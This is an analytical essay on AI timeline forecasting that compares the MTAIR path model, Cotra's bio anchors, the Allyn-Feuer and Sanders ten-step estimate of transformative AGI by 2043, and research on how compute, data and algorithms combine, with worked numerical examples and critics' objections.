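Whether suitable data will exist depends largely on whether the hard paths hypothesis is true. Richard Ngo proposed this hypothesis and its alternative, the easy paths hypothesis, in *Environments as a Bottleneck in AGI Development* (2020). The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments would lead a capable learner to general intelligence, whereas the hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare and most learners would develop only narrow skills. An environment is whatever a system trains on, including games, simulations and collections of text.

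Ngo's main argument for hard paths comes from the history of AI. Researchers once thought chess demanded general intelligence, but training on chess produced systems that could only play chess. Training on Go and StarCraft had similar results. A network learns what its training rewards, and developers can't directly reward it for succeeding at tasks they never set.

People became intelligent without anyone designing their environment, but Ngo answers that this is a biased sample. Only creatures whose environment produced intelligence can ask the question, so their existence shows that such environments are possible but not that they are common. He suggests imagining other animals with as many neurons as a person, without the extra weight or energy use, and letting only their brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expects most still wouldn't do advanced mathematics, because they live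 alone, have no use for language or can't handle complex tools.

Commenters on Ngo's post made two good objections. One pointed out that a lack of suitable environments wasn't what held research back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good Go simulator, for example. Ngo replied that his claim concerned the coming decades, and asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times the compute and algorithms from ten years ahead. Another commenter noted that speakers and listeners had to evolve together, since neither is much use without the other, but that AI systems can skip this stage by learning from existing human text. Ngo accepted this point and edited his post. He also agreed that GPT-3's generality had made him think the environment mattered less than he had supposed.

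In MTAIR, the hard paths hypothesis becomes more probable if the evolution of human intelligence required a very unlikely step, or if a learner needs a body. It becomes less probable if small improvements in intelligence are easy to make near the human level. The hypothesis affects both the deep-learning path and a separate path based on simulated evolution.

Its effect can be large. In the following example the numbers are invented. A forecaster sees a 70% chance of enough hardware by 2040. Suitable data will exist by then with a probability of 80% if easy paths are common and 20% if they are rare. If the forecaster gives the hard paths hypothesis a 30% chance, the deep-learning path succeeds by 2040 with probability

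0.7 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.43.

If they give it an 80% chance, the result is

0.7 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.22.

Two people can therefore agree on every hardware estimate and still differ by a factor of two.

Evidence since 2020 has mostly counted against the strong form of the hypothesis, because training on ordinary text has produced far broader abilities than training on games did. But Claude Opus 5 did poorly with an unfamiliar combination of game rules, which suggests that systems may still do best on tasks that resemble their training. If so, developers can keep making progress by building new environments, but they may need a great many.

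### The brain emulation path

The brain emulation path needs hardware, a scan, a way to turn the scan into a working model, a simulated or robotic body, and society's permission. MTAIR includes permission because many people find brain emulation disturbing, which could deter funding even if the technology works.

MTAIR's standard for a brain emulation is lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's. The emulation only has to behave like a capable human being, not like the particular person whose brain was scanned. The team compare this to weather simulation, where producing a realistic storm is much easier than predicting next month's storms.

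The hardware needed to simulate a brain depends on the level of detail. The more computation the brain performs, the more likely it is that a model would have to include important events at very small scales. The brain's own computation is only a lower limit, because simulating a system can take far more computation than the system itself performs, as it does when simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

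Scanning technology is a bottleneck on this path because it provides the map of the brain's structure and because neuroscientists need it to discover how the parts behave. Even with the technology available, that discovery takes years of laboratory work. If scanning requires tiny machines inside the brain, the path also depends on the development of those machines.

The neuroscience may also have to wait for a theory of how the mind works at a higher level, to check that the simulated parts are behaving properly. Let *S* be the date of adequate scanning, *L* the lag before neuroscientists have used it to learn what they need, and *C* the date of the higher-level theory. Then

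without the theory: neuroscience ready at *S* + *L*

with the theory: neuroscience ready at max(*S* + *L*, *C*).

Both the line that applies and the length of the lag depend on whether brain parts influence one another through many "side channels", meaning routes other than their main inputs and outputs. There could be many, because evolution uses whatever works, or few, because parts that pass signals reliably would have an advantage. Suppose adequate scanning arrives in 2035. With few side channels and a lag of five years, the neuroscience is ready in 2040. With many side channels and a lag of 15 years, the lag ends in 2050, but the neuroscience also needs a theory that arrives in 2055, so it isn't ready until then.

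### The other five paths and the outside view

The remaining paths follow the same pattern of hardware plus software, but most have much less detail.

| Path | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Evolution anchor | A suitable environment, which depends on the hard paths hypothesis |
| Hybrid of statistical and symbolic AI | The deep-learning requirement, adjusted up or down | Less likely if simple methods with more compute usually win |
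| Cognitive science | Lifetime anchor | Enough understanding of how people think and learn |
| Neuromorphic AI, which borrows low-level processes from the brain | Lifetime anchor | Some of the neuroscience needed for emulation |
| Other methods | Not specified | A yearly chance that someone invents a new approach |

For the last row, the team counts six approaches in the 65 years from 1956 to 2021, which implies about a 9% chance of a new one each year. A new approach might need about 20 years to mature. On these estimates, an approach that doesn't exist yet would take about 30 years on average to produce HLMI, so it would determine when HLMI arrives only if the other paths were slow.

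The date of the first successful path is one of three estimates, which the team average with weights. The others are outside views, which ignore how HLMI would work. One extrapolates the rate at which AI is automating jobs or reaching human level in different fields of research. The other treats HLMI as one more ambitious project, such as nuclear power or a cure for cancer. The team illustrate this method with three projects that produced two successes in about 88 years of combined effort, or 2.3% a year. Repeated failure suggests that a problem is hard, so the yearly chance declines:

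P = 1/(*Y* + 44),

where *Y* is the number of years researchers have already tried. For 2022, 66 years after 1956, the chance is 1/110, or 0.9%. If the formula held indefinitely, the even-odds date for HLMI would be about 2130. The team call this example dubious, and their alternative version, which counts doublings of compute instead of years, can give much earlier dates. But the final forecast clearly depends a great deal on the weight of the outside views, and no amount of detail about the seven paths can settle that weight.

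### Why AND and OR gates bias the dates

MTAIR takes the earliest date among the paths, and the team acknowledge that this tends to make the forecast too early. Suppose two paths would both reach high-level machine intelligence in 2040, and a forecaster estimates each date with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is five years. Each estimate is right on average, but the earlier of the two is usually too early.

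The size of the bias follows from a simple identity. The earlier of two dates lies below their midpoint by half the distance between them. For two independent normal estimates with the same mean, the average distance is 2σ/√π, so

average of the earlier date = 2040 − σ/√π = 2040 − 2.8 ≈ 2037.

An AND gate has the opposite effect. If a path needs both hardware and software, and each will actually arrive in 2040, the later of the two estimates averages 2040 + 2.8, or about 2043. MTAIR contains both kinds of gate, and the team left the biases uncorrected because they didn't know which was larger. The table shows the combined effect when every estimate is again centred on 2040 and all the errors are independent.

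| Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|
| Earlier of two paths, one requirement each | 2037.2 |
| Later of two requirements | 2042.8 |
| Earlier of two paths, two requirements each | 2040.5 |
| Earliest of seven paths, one requirement each | 2033.2 |
| Earliest of seven paths, two requirements each | 2037.4 |

With two paths the biases nearly cancel, but with seven the OR gate's bias is larger. In practice its bias should be smaller than this, because all the paths use the same hardware forecast and several share anchors, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the errors of two paths have a correlation of 0.8, the bias falls from 2.8 years to 1.3. The bias also shrinks if one path is far ahead of the rest, because an error of a few years is then unlikely to change which path comes first.

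The early result can also be correct. A five-year spread could reflect real uncertainty about the future, such as which laboratory gets funding, rather than errors in estimating a fixed date. In that case the first of two independent paths really would arrive around 2037 on average, because either one could come early. A forecaster who moved the date later to correct for bias would make the forecast worse.

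### What the team left unfinished

MTAIR's map has no loops, so later nodes can't affect earlier ones. The team included the possibility that AI systems short of HLMI speed up research on chips and algorithms, but they couldn't represent the full feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and so produces still better AI. Later models, such as the AI Futures Model, are built around this feedback. The MTAIR team also left out the effect of AI systems short of HLMI on economic growth, and the effect of larger hardware orders on hardware prices.

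The model also has little detail on the software side of several paths. For the hybrid and cognitive-science paths, the team said they didn't know how best to model success and asked readers for ideas. As a result, the model is most detailed where quantities are easiest to calculate. Someone who expects HLMI to require new ideas will care most about the parts with the least detail.

The team planned to get the model's numbers by questioning experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the sequence, explains that they started with vocabulary because experts may use terms such as HLMI in different senses. They tried pile sorting, a technique from anthropology in which participants sort cards with AI terms into groups, explain their reasons and add cards for anything missing. Comparing the piles should show where experts understand the subject differently. The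 team had tested the technique among themselves but not with outside experts, and they had no good way to summarise the results. They also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the map itself was wrong, which would reduce confidence in every output.

A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), combined the separate posts and presented a first software version that "can incorporate probability estimates". Its abstract includes no expert estimates or resulting forecast, and the team appears never to have published a run with elicited estimates. MTAIR has therefore produced no prediction that events could confirm or refute. So far it has been useful for showing which disagreements affect which dates.

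A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), used language models to turn written arguments into networks of linked probabilities, to avoid the slow work of building such maps by hand. Meyer reports that this took minutes instead of weeks for one well-known argument about AI risk, but that the extraction was imperfect and the checks preliminary. Even a perfect extraction would recover only what an author had already written, so it couldn't replace asking experts about the arrows they disagree on.

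### How Cotra's anchors have fared

Cotra's original report did produce a forecast, with a median around 2050, which she shortened to 2040 in 2022. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that she was right about the hard parts. AI improved mainly through more compute, and spending and chip prices roughly followed the course she expected. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, while Epoch AI's later figure was 3.0 times.

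She had drawn mainly on a single study of image recognition, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold depending on whether the task is already easy for AI, as image recognition was, or still at the frontier.

The error matters so much because it compounds. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander puts its expected growth at 3.6-fold a year and its actual growth at 10.7-fold. (*Takeoff Speeds Update*, which revises a later model by Tom Davidson, gives about 2.5-fold and 12-fold.) Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations. If HLMI needs 10^12 times as much effective compute, a constant growth rate gives

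at 3.6-fold: 12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = 21.6 years, or about 2042

at 10.7-fold: 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 = 11.7 years, or about 2032.

Cotra's own calculation was more elaborate, but this version shows why her choice of anchor mattered less than her growth rate. A tenfold error in the anchor would move the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster rate. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's and adds feedback from AI to AI research, the resulting estimate was 2030. This supports the method only weakly, because he made the correction after the fact and HLMI hasn't arrived to test the new date.

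*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher, noting that more than 90% of the evolution anchor's computation takes place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little obvious bearing on how people became intelligent. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible one. The critic compares this to an economist whose extreme forecasts involve the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens. Those might cancel out too, but nobody would trust the forecasts in between. This is a fair criticism of how Cotra chose the anchors, but it doesn't explain her late date, because removing the extreme anchors would hardly have changed it.

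The critic also argues that AI has sped up partly because developers let models compute for longer while answering, which Cotra's model didn't cover. One commenter replied that the extra computing soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had warned that researchers would find some faster route if deep learning looked likely to take until the 2050s. In MTAIR's terms, he identified an OR gate that Cotra had left out. So far deep learning itself has progressed faster than Cotra expected, but Yudkowsky's reason for preferring earlier dates was sound.

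MTAIR's deep-learning path divides the problem in the same way as Cotra's report, so it would share her error if a user entered her rate of algorithmic progress. However, the team planned to use ranges for many inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for using single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, which made her model overconfident. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. By the simple calculation above, a user who gave a one-in-four chance to growth of 10.7-fold a year would have given at least the same chance to HLMI by 2032.

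## A 2023 estimate that multiplies a chain of necessary steps

In the MTAIR model, HLMI arrives when the first of seven paths is completed. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders instead multiplied the probabilities of ten steps they considered necessary, and got 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, but they wrote the paper independently of their employers for an Open Philanthropy essay contest.

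They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including manual work, for no more than a person would cost, which they take to be $25 an hour. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't qualify, and neither would a cheap one that failed at many jobs. There must also be enough chips, power and robots for AI to do most of the world's work. Sanders said they would have given higher odds to AI that was only as smart as people, or that more than doubled world output.

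### The ten steps

The last column of the table shows what the final answer would be if each row's step were certain and the other nine stayed the same.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far | Answer if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Running cost below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
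| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Much larger production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey were far more optimistic, giving a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. They were judging only feasibility, but this explains just a little of the gap, since the chain still gives only 1.4% without the steps for robots and for chips and power.

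Each probability is meant to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

P(all ten) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

The 46% estimate for chips and power is therefore conditional on already having the algorithms, fast learning, low running cost and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have given a much lower figure without those conditions. They also assumed that a world on track for transformative AGI would face more risk from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and less from natural pandemics.

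The last five steps concern only events severe enough to push AGI past 2043. For example, the paper puts the chance of a depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years. The 95% in the table implies about half of those depressions would delay AGI that long.

### Learning speed and running cost

The 40% for learning reflects how slowly the real world provides feedback. A program can master Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game and score the result. Driving simulations are less accurate, so companies that develop self-driving cars send fleets out for millions of miles and pay people to supervise them. When a system has to learn from the consequences of its own actions, some of the training must happen in sequence. Sanders found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children in parallel. If the right algorithms appeared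 only in 2038, developers would have a few years to train them for nearly every job.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in an online discussion of the paper that developers can run 10,000 copies of a system at once. He expected this to cut the time needed by at least a factor of ten, which would be enough. Another commenter noted that only one machine needs to learn a skill, since developers can copy it to the others, while each new doctor has to go through medical school.

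Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 16% for running cost on an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which falls between levels 4 and 5 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. An early AGI might need anywhere from 10^16 to 10^25 operations a second. They thought success would require the combined efficiency of hardware and software to improve at least 100,000-fold relative to the computers of 2023, the brain or both.

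Christiano was more sceptical of this step than of any other. If driving takes 1% of the brain, the paper's estimate implies that it needs 10^18 to 10^19 operations a second, but he estimated that the computers in self-driving cars perform about 10^14. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his mind because the cars still learned slowly and coped badly with snow, unfamiliar signs and unmapped routes. He said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's 16% probability. Raising it to 36% would make the paper's final estimate 0.9%.

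### How sensitive the product is

No single step can rescue the forecast, as the last column of the table shows, but modest changes to all ten can. If every step has the same probability *p*, the answer is *p*^10:

| Probability of each step | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.93 | 48% |

The first row reproduces the paper's estimate because 0.58 is the geometric mean of its ten probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that they would find it difficult to get above 10%. But halving each step's chance of failure, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the result to 12%, thirty times the published estimate.

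The product is most wrong when all the errors are in the same direction. Suppose ten estimates are each wrong by a factor of 1.2. If each is independently too high or too low, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If all ten are too low, it will be wrong by a factor of 6.2. A forecaster who is generally too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI will make errors in the same direction.

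Sanders argued that the low estimate came from uncertainty rather than confidence. He and Allyn-Feuer were unsure about nearly every step, and ten uncertain steps seldom all succeed. His argument holds if the steps are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right. But the estimate puts the odds at about 250 to 1 against, so even a small chance that the list is wrong could affect the overall probability more than any step on it.

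### Early success as evidence about later steps

Several commenters objected that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI progress will turn out to be either fast or slow, with equal probability. Each of five steps has a 90% chance of success in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow one. Seen from today, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 8%. The true chance is

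0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.3^5 = 30%.

The correct conditional probabilities rise with each step, from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, because each success is evidence of the fast world. Their product is also 30%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this, and the 46% for chips and power is their main example. Commenters still found places where the pair seemed to have forgotten their own conditions. The 70% for war depends heavily on the risk that China invades Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If the world has already expanded chip production enormously, Taiwan is probably less critical. Sanders accepted this and said the estimate might be too closely tied to where chip factories were in 2023. Similarly, strict regulation would slow work on algorithms and chips, so a world that has succeeded at both is less likely to have it.

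One commenter objected that if the first five steps have only a 1% chance of success by 2043, any success would usually come just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war to interfere. Sanders explained that the wars and pandemics come earlier. The first five figures are conditional on nothing derailing progress, and the last five give the chance that nothing does.

### Trade-offs and missing routes

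Even with perfect conditional probabilities, the estimate can be too low if some steps aren't necessary. Christiano argued that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose AGI needs a millionfold improvement from hardware and software combined, and each has an independent 50% chance of improving more than a thousandfold. The probability that both do is 25%. But a 10,000-fold gain in software would make up for a 100-fold gain in hardware. If the likely gains are spread evenly around a thousandfold on a logarithmic scale, the chance that they multiply to at least a million is 50%. With five such factors, multiplying the separate probabilities gives 3%, although the true probability is still 50%.

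Christiano later acknowledged that the paper combines hardware and software in the step for running cost. He then questioned what the separate 60% for algorithms was meant to measure, because a method that fails on today's computers might work with vastly more compute. Sanders answered that the 60% was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. This definition makes the step clearer but counts part of the cost problem twice, unless the 16% fully accounts for success on the earlier step.

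The paper's general defence is that its steps don't assume any particular design, so they could apply to different kinds of AGI. But the last five steps include only events that could slow AI down. One commenter added three that could speed it up: an international race, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on track to AGI, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%.

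The commenter conceded that, on the paper's figures, AGI would miss 2043 by decades in most worlds, so rescuing it would be harder than derailing it. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't assigned these scenarios an explicit probability and said it was very reasonable to assign one. This objection is the most damaging because it changes the final estimate so much without altering any of the ten original figures.

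### Lengthening the list

"Multiple-stage fallacy" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and trusting the small product. Critics of the paper pointed out that anyone can make almost any event look unlikely this way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves warned that a framework with ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds.

A long chain of steps doesn't distort the estimate if the probabilities are right. A step with a 60% chance can be split into two with chances of 75% and 80%, and the product stays the same. But people seldom put the chance of avoiding a danger as high as 99.9%, even when the danger is remote. Adding ten more disruptions, such as an attack on the power grid or the collapse of American democracy, and giving each a 95% chance of being avoided would cut the paper's estimate by 40%. A commenter who mentioned these two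 examples suggested estimating a single probability for all such disruptions together.

Another commenter defended the method by noting that it works well for estimating how many website visitors will become customers. But a company can count how many people pass each stage and correct its estimates every week, and nobody has comparable data for AGI.

### What critics could and couldn't dispute

Breaking the 0.4% forecast into steps lets critics say exactly where they disagree, which a single unexplained figure would not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked critics to supply their own figures, and some did so in part. One put the chance of having suitable algorithms before 2030 above 50%, and another thought the world probably already had enough chips.

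Christiano declined to fill in the list because he couldn't tell what several of the steps meant. For instance, the quality of robot needed depends on how capable the AI is. He and Sanders agreed that they differed most on how much AI would speed up AI research, which isn't one of the ten steps. Christiano thought that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI. Sanders expected a smaller effect. He argued that if AI did half the work at OpenAI, which he thought had about 400 employees, they could do the work of 800 but would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Faster AI research would raise the probability of several steps at once, so a reader who compares the figures one step at a time may miss why they differ.

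### Running cost, robots and chips by 2026

Evidence from 2026 makes the running-cost step look more likely. OpenAI estimated that its ten sets of mathematical results cost $2,000, which would pay for only 80 hours of human work at $25 an hour, but that estimate leaves out failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom's test includes failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra's two Erdős solutions cost at most $20,400 in total. That would pay a mathematician for about 20 weeks at the same rate, and few mathematicians could expect to solve two such problems in that time.

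In 2023, a commenter noted that GPT-4 could write text far more cheaply than a person. AI has since become cheap at much harder work, but the step covers nearly all jobs, and many have no meaningful AI price because no system can do them. Software trends are also encouraging. If running costs fell threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for algorithmic progress, a 100,000-fold reduction would take about ten and a half years. That estimate is for training, however, so running costs may fall at a different rate.

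The learning step has had a weaker test. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in few moves, but a computer simulates and scores the games, and Sanders had accepted from the start that AI could learn quickly under such conditions.

None of these results involves a robot. Sanders thought existing robot bodies were too poor for most jobs, even with a human-level mind in control, and he offered a simple piece of evidence. Many people would be happy to operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any companies hired them. Widespread use of remotely operated robots would therefore be a good indicator that the bodies were ready, even before AI could control them. He also explained how progress in self-driving would change his view of AGI:

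| Observation | Effect on his odds |
|---|---|
| By 2030, self-driving taxis still struggle with crowded car parks and rare situations | Lower |
| By 2030, they are common across the United States but rare in most other countries | None |
| By 2030, they are better than people on many measures, including speed and choice of route | Higher |
| By 2030, they learn new areas and road rules quickly and spread to all countries | Much higher |
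| By 2043, most cars and trucks still need drivers | Much lower |

The dates haven't arrived, so the robot step can't yet be judged by these tests.

The step on chips and power is also hard to grade, though spending on AI computing has kept rising. How much of each is needed depends on the running-cost step. If an AI worker takes 10^16 operations a second, the world needs one ten-thousandth as many chips as it would at 10^20. Physical limits on chips, power and data affect training as well as use.

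Raising the figure for algorithms to 80%, for learning to 60% and for running cost to 50%, while leaving the other seven unchanged, gives a result of 2.5%, about six times the original. Anyone who finds a 50% chance by 2043 plausible would still have to reject much of the chain itself.

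## How compute, data and algorithms depend on one another

Christiano objected to the 2023 chain of ten steps partly because strength in one input, such as software, can make up for weakness in another, such as hardware. Researchers can test how far this is true, because AI's inputs have a measurable history. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed building models of this kind and described four links between hardware and software:

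1. Faster hardware improves what a given algorithm can do, for example by letting it train a larger network on more data.
2. Better software makes more hardware usable, by spreading one job across many machines.
3. Improving either one lets a system do the same task faster.
4. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner.

Brundage left the strength of these links for others to measure. He cited Katja Grace's 2013 finding that, in several fields, better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to performance as better hardware. But nobody can separate the two contributions this neatly if researchers need hardware to find the algorithms, or if the algorithms improve performance only on large machines.

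### A scaling law for compute and data

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The best-known law comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use it in this form:

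*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second and third terms are the additional loss from limited model size and limited data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text.

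For a developer with 10^24 operations of compute, the best split is a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 4.0 trillion tokens. At that point, 0.34 times the model penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty, so moving a little compute from model size to data makes no difference. The table shows what happens if compute then grows a hundredfold, with and without new data.

| Training run | Operations | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above 1.69 |
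|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10^24 | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 0.221 |
| Model and data both grow | 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 0.109 |
| Only the model grows | 10^26 | 4.1 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 0.142 |

A balanced run could match the last row with only 18 times the starting compute, so the lack of new data wastes more than four-fifths of the compute used. Enlarging the model further would help less and less. The data penalty stays at 0.121 however large the model gets, so a model trained on 4 trillion tokens can never beat a balanced run with about 50 times the starting compute.

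Compute and data therefore combine in a way that lies between an AND gate and an OR gate. A shortage of data doesn't stop progress at once, but it makes each further unit of compute less useful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to map this by giving each arrow an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. At the starting point above, 1% more parameters or 1% more data would each cut the avoidable loss by 0.15%. In the last row, the figures are 0.05% for parameters and 0.24% for data. Because an arrow's strength can change as the inputs grow, a map with fixed weights would soon be out of date.

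The formula is less reliable about the exact balance between data and model size. In the example, it gives an optimum of 98 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla study's rule of thumb is about 20. The choice matters little, because according to the formula a developer who used 20 would need only about a fifth more compute to reach the same loss.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

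Before Chinchilla, many researchers followed a 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, which put most additional compute into larger models and little into data. Correcting this was an algorithmic advance, since it let developers reach the same loss with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the saving, on the assumption that developers had followed the Kaplan rule and that the Chinchilla law is true:

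| Operations | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | None |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7-fold |
| 10^24 | 18-fold |

Anyone can apply the better rule for free, but a researcher with a small computer gains nothing from it. Gains like this are scale-dependent, whereas a scale-invariant gain saves the same fraction of compute in small and large runs.

Gundlach and colleagues ran two sets of experiments to find out which kind of improvement has driven progress. They first took a small, modern Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced individual components with older ones. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then compared the complete modern design with an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, and found a 7.9-fold reduction, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold.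 The gains from different improvements partly overlap, so combining the gains claimed in individual papers exaggerates progress.

In the second set, they trained families of models at different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. One family was a "retro" Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. For each family, they fitted the avoidable loss to compute *C* raised to a negative power to measure how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

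| Family | Loss falls in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | *C*^−0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | *C*^−0.089 |
| LSTM | *C*^−0.067 |

The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate as compute grows, so the later refinements help about as much in small runs as in large ones. The LSTM improves more slowly. To keep matching a Transformer, it needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 = 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

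Extended to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical figure for notable AI models in 2023 though not for the most powerful ones, these trends give a total saving since the LSTM of about 3,360-fold:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, researchers would still have had the Transformer but would have missed much of the benefit. Measured algorithmic progress therefore depends on compute by the intervention test.

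The size of the effect is much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues had eight older graphics chips for three days, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises them for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total saving could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves anchored to the experimental results. A better-tuned LSTM would also reduce the gap. But the scale-dependent advances still accounted for most of the progress in each of these checks.

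### How much of the progress was better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they couldn't measure improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the text and the recipe for building the model. They trained combinations of seven published recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored each model on ten fairly easy tests.

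At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text collection to the 2025 one cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, while switching to the 2025 model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the difference between the collections came from filtering. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, whereas the 2025 collection was filtered by a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

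The gains from better data and better models seem to overlap, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. If they were fully independent, the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, but Patel and Han's combined figure of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The components in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments overlapped in a similar way.

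These results may not hold for large models. Small networks have little capacity to waste on poor text, but large ones can learn from almost anything, and strict filtering may leave them too little text to train on. Patel and Han also think that measuring compute savings undervalues work on models, since many innovations prevent large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Such work makes more hardware usable, as Brundage described in 2015. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all progress not explained by compute. Using that label on a dependency map can obscure a dependency on data.

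### Finding new algorithms

Compute might also limit how quickly researchers discover innovations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments needed only about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, though testing some of them required many chips.

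Barnett calculated that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if each researcher had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute required per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no training. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 operations in 2028.

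His estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small experiments can also lead researchers to discard an idea that would have worked with more compute. Researchers may therefore need little compute to come up with ideas but a lot to find out which ones matter. A strict limit on compute, for example, would have allowed researchers to invent the Transformer but prevented most of the savings that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to it.

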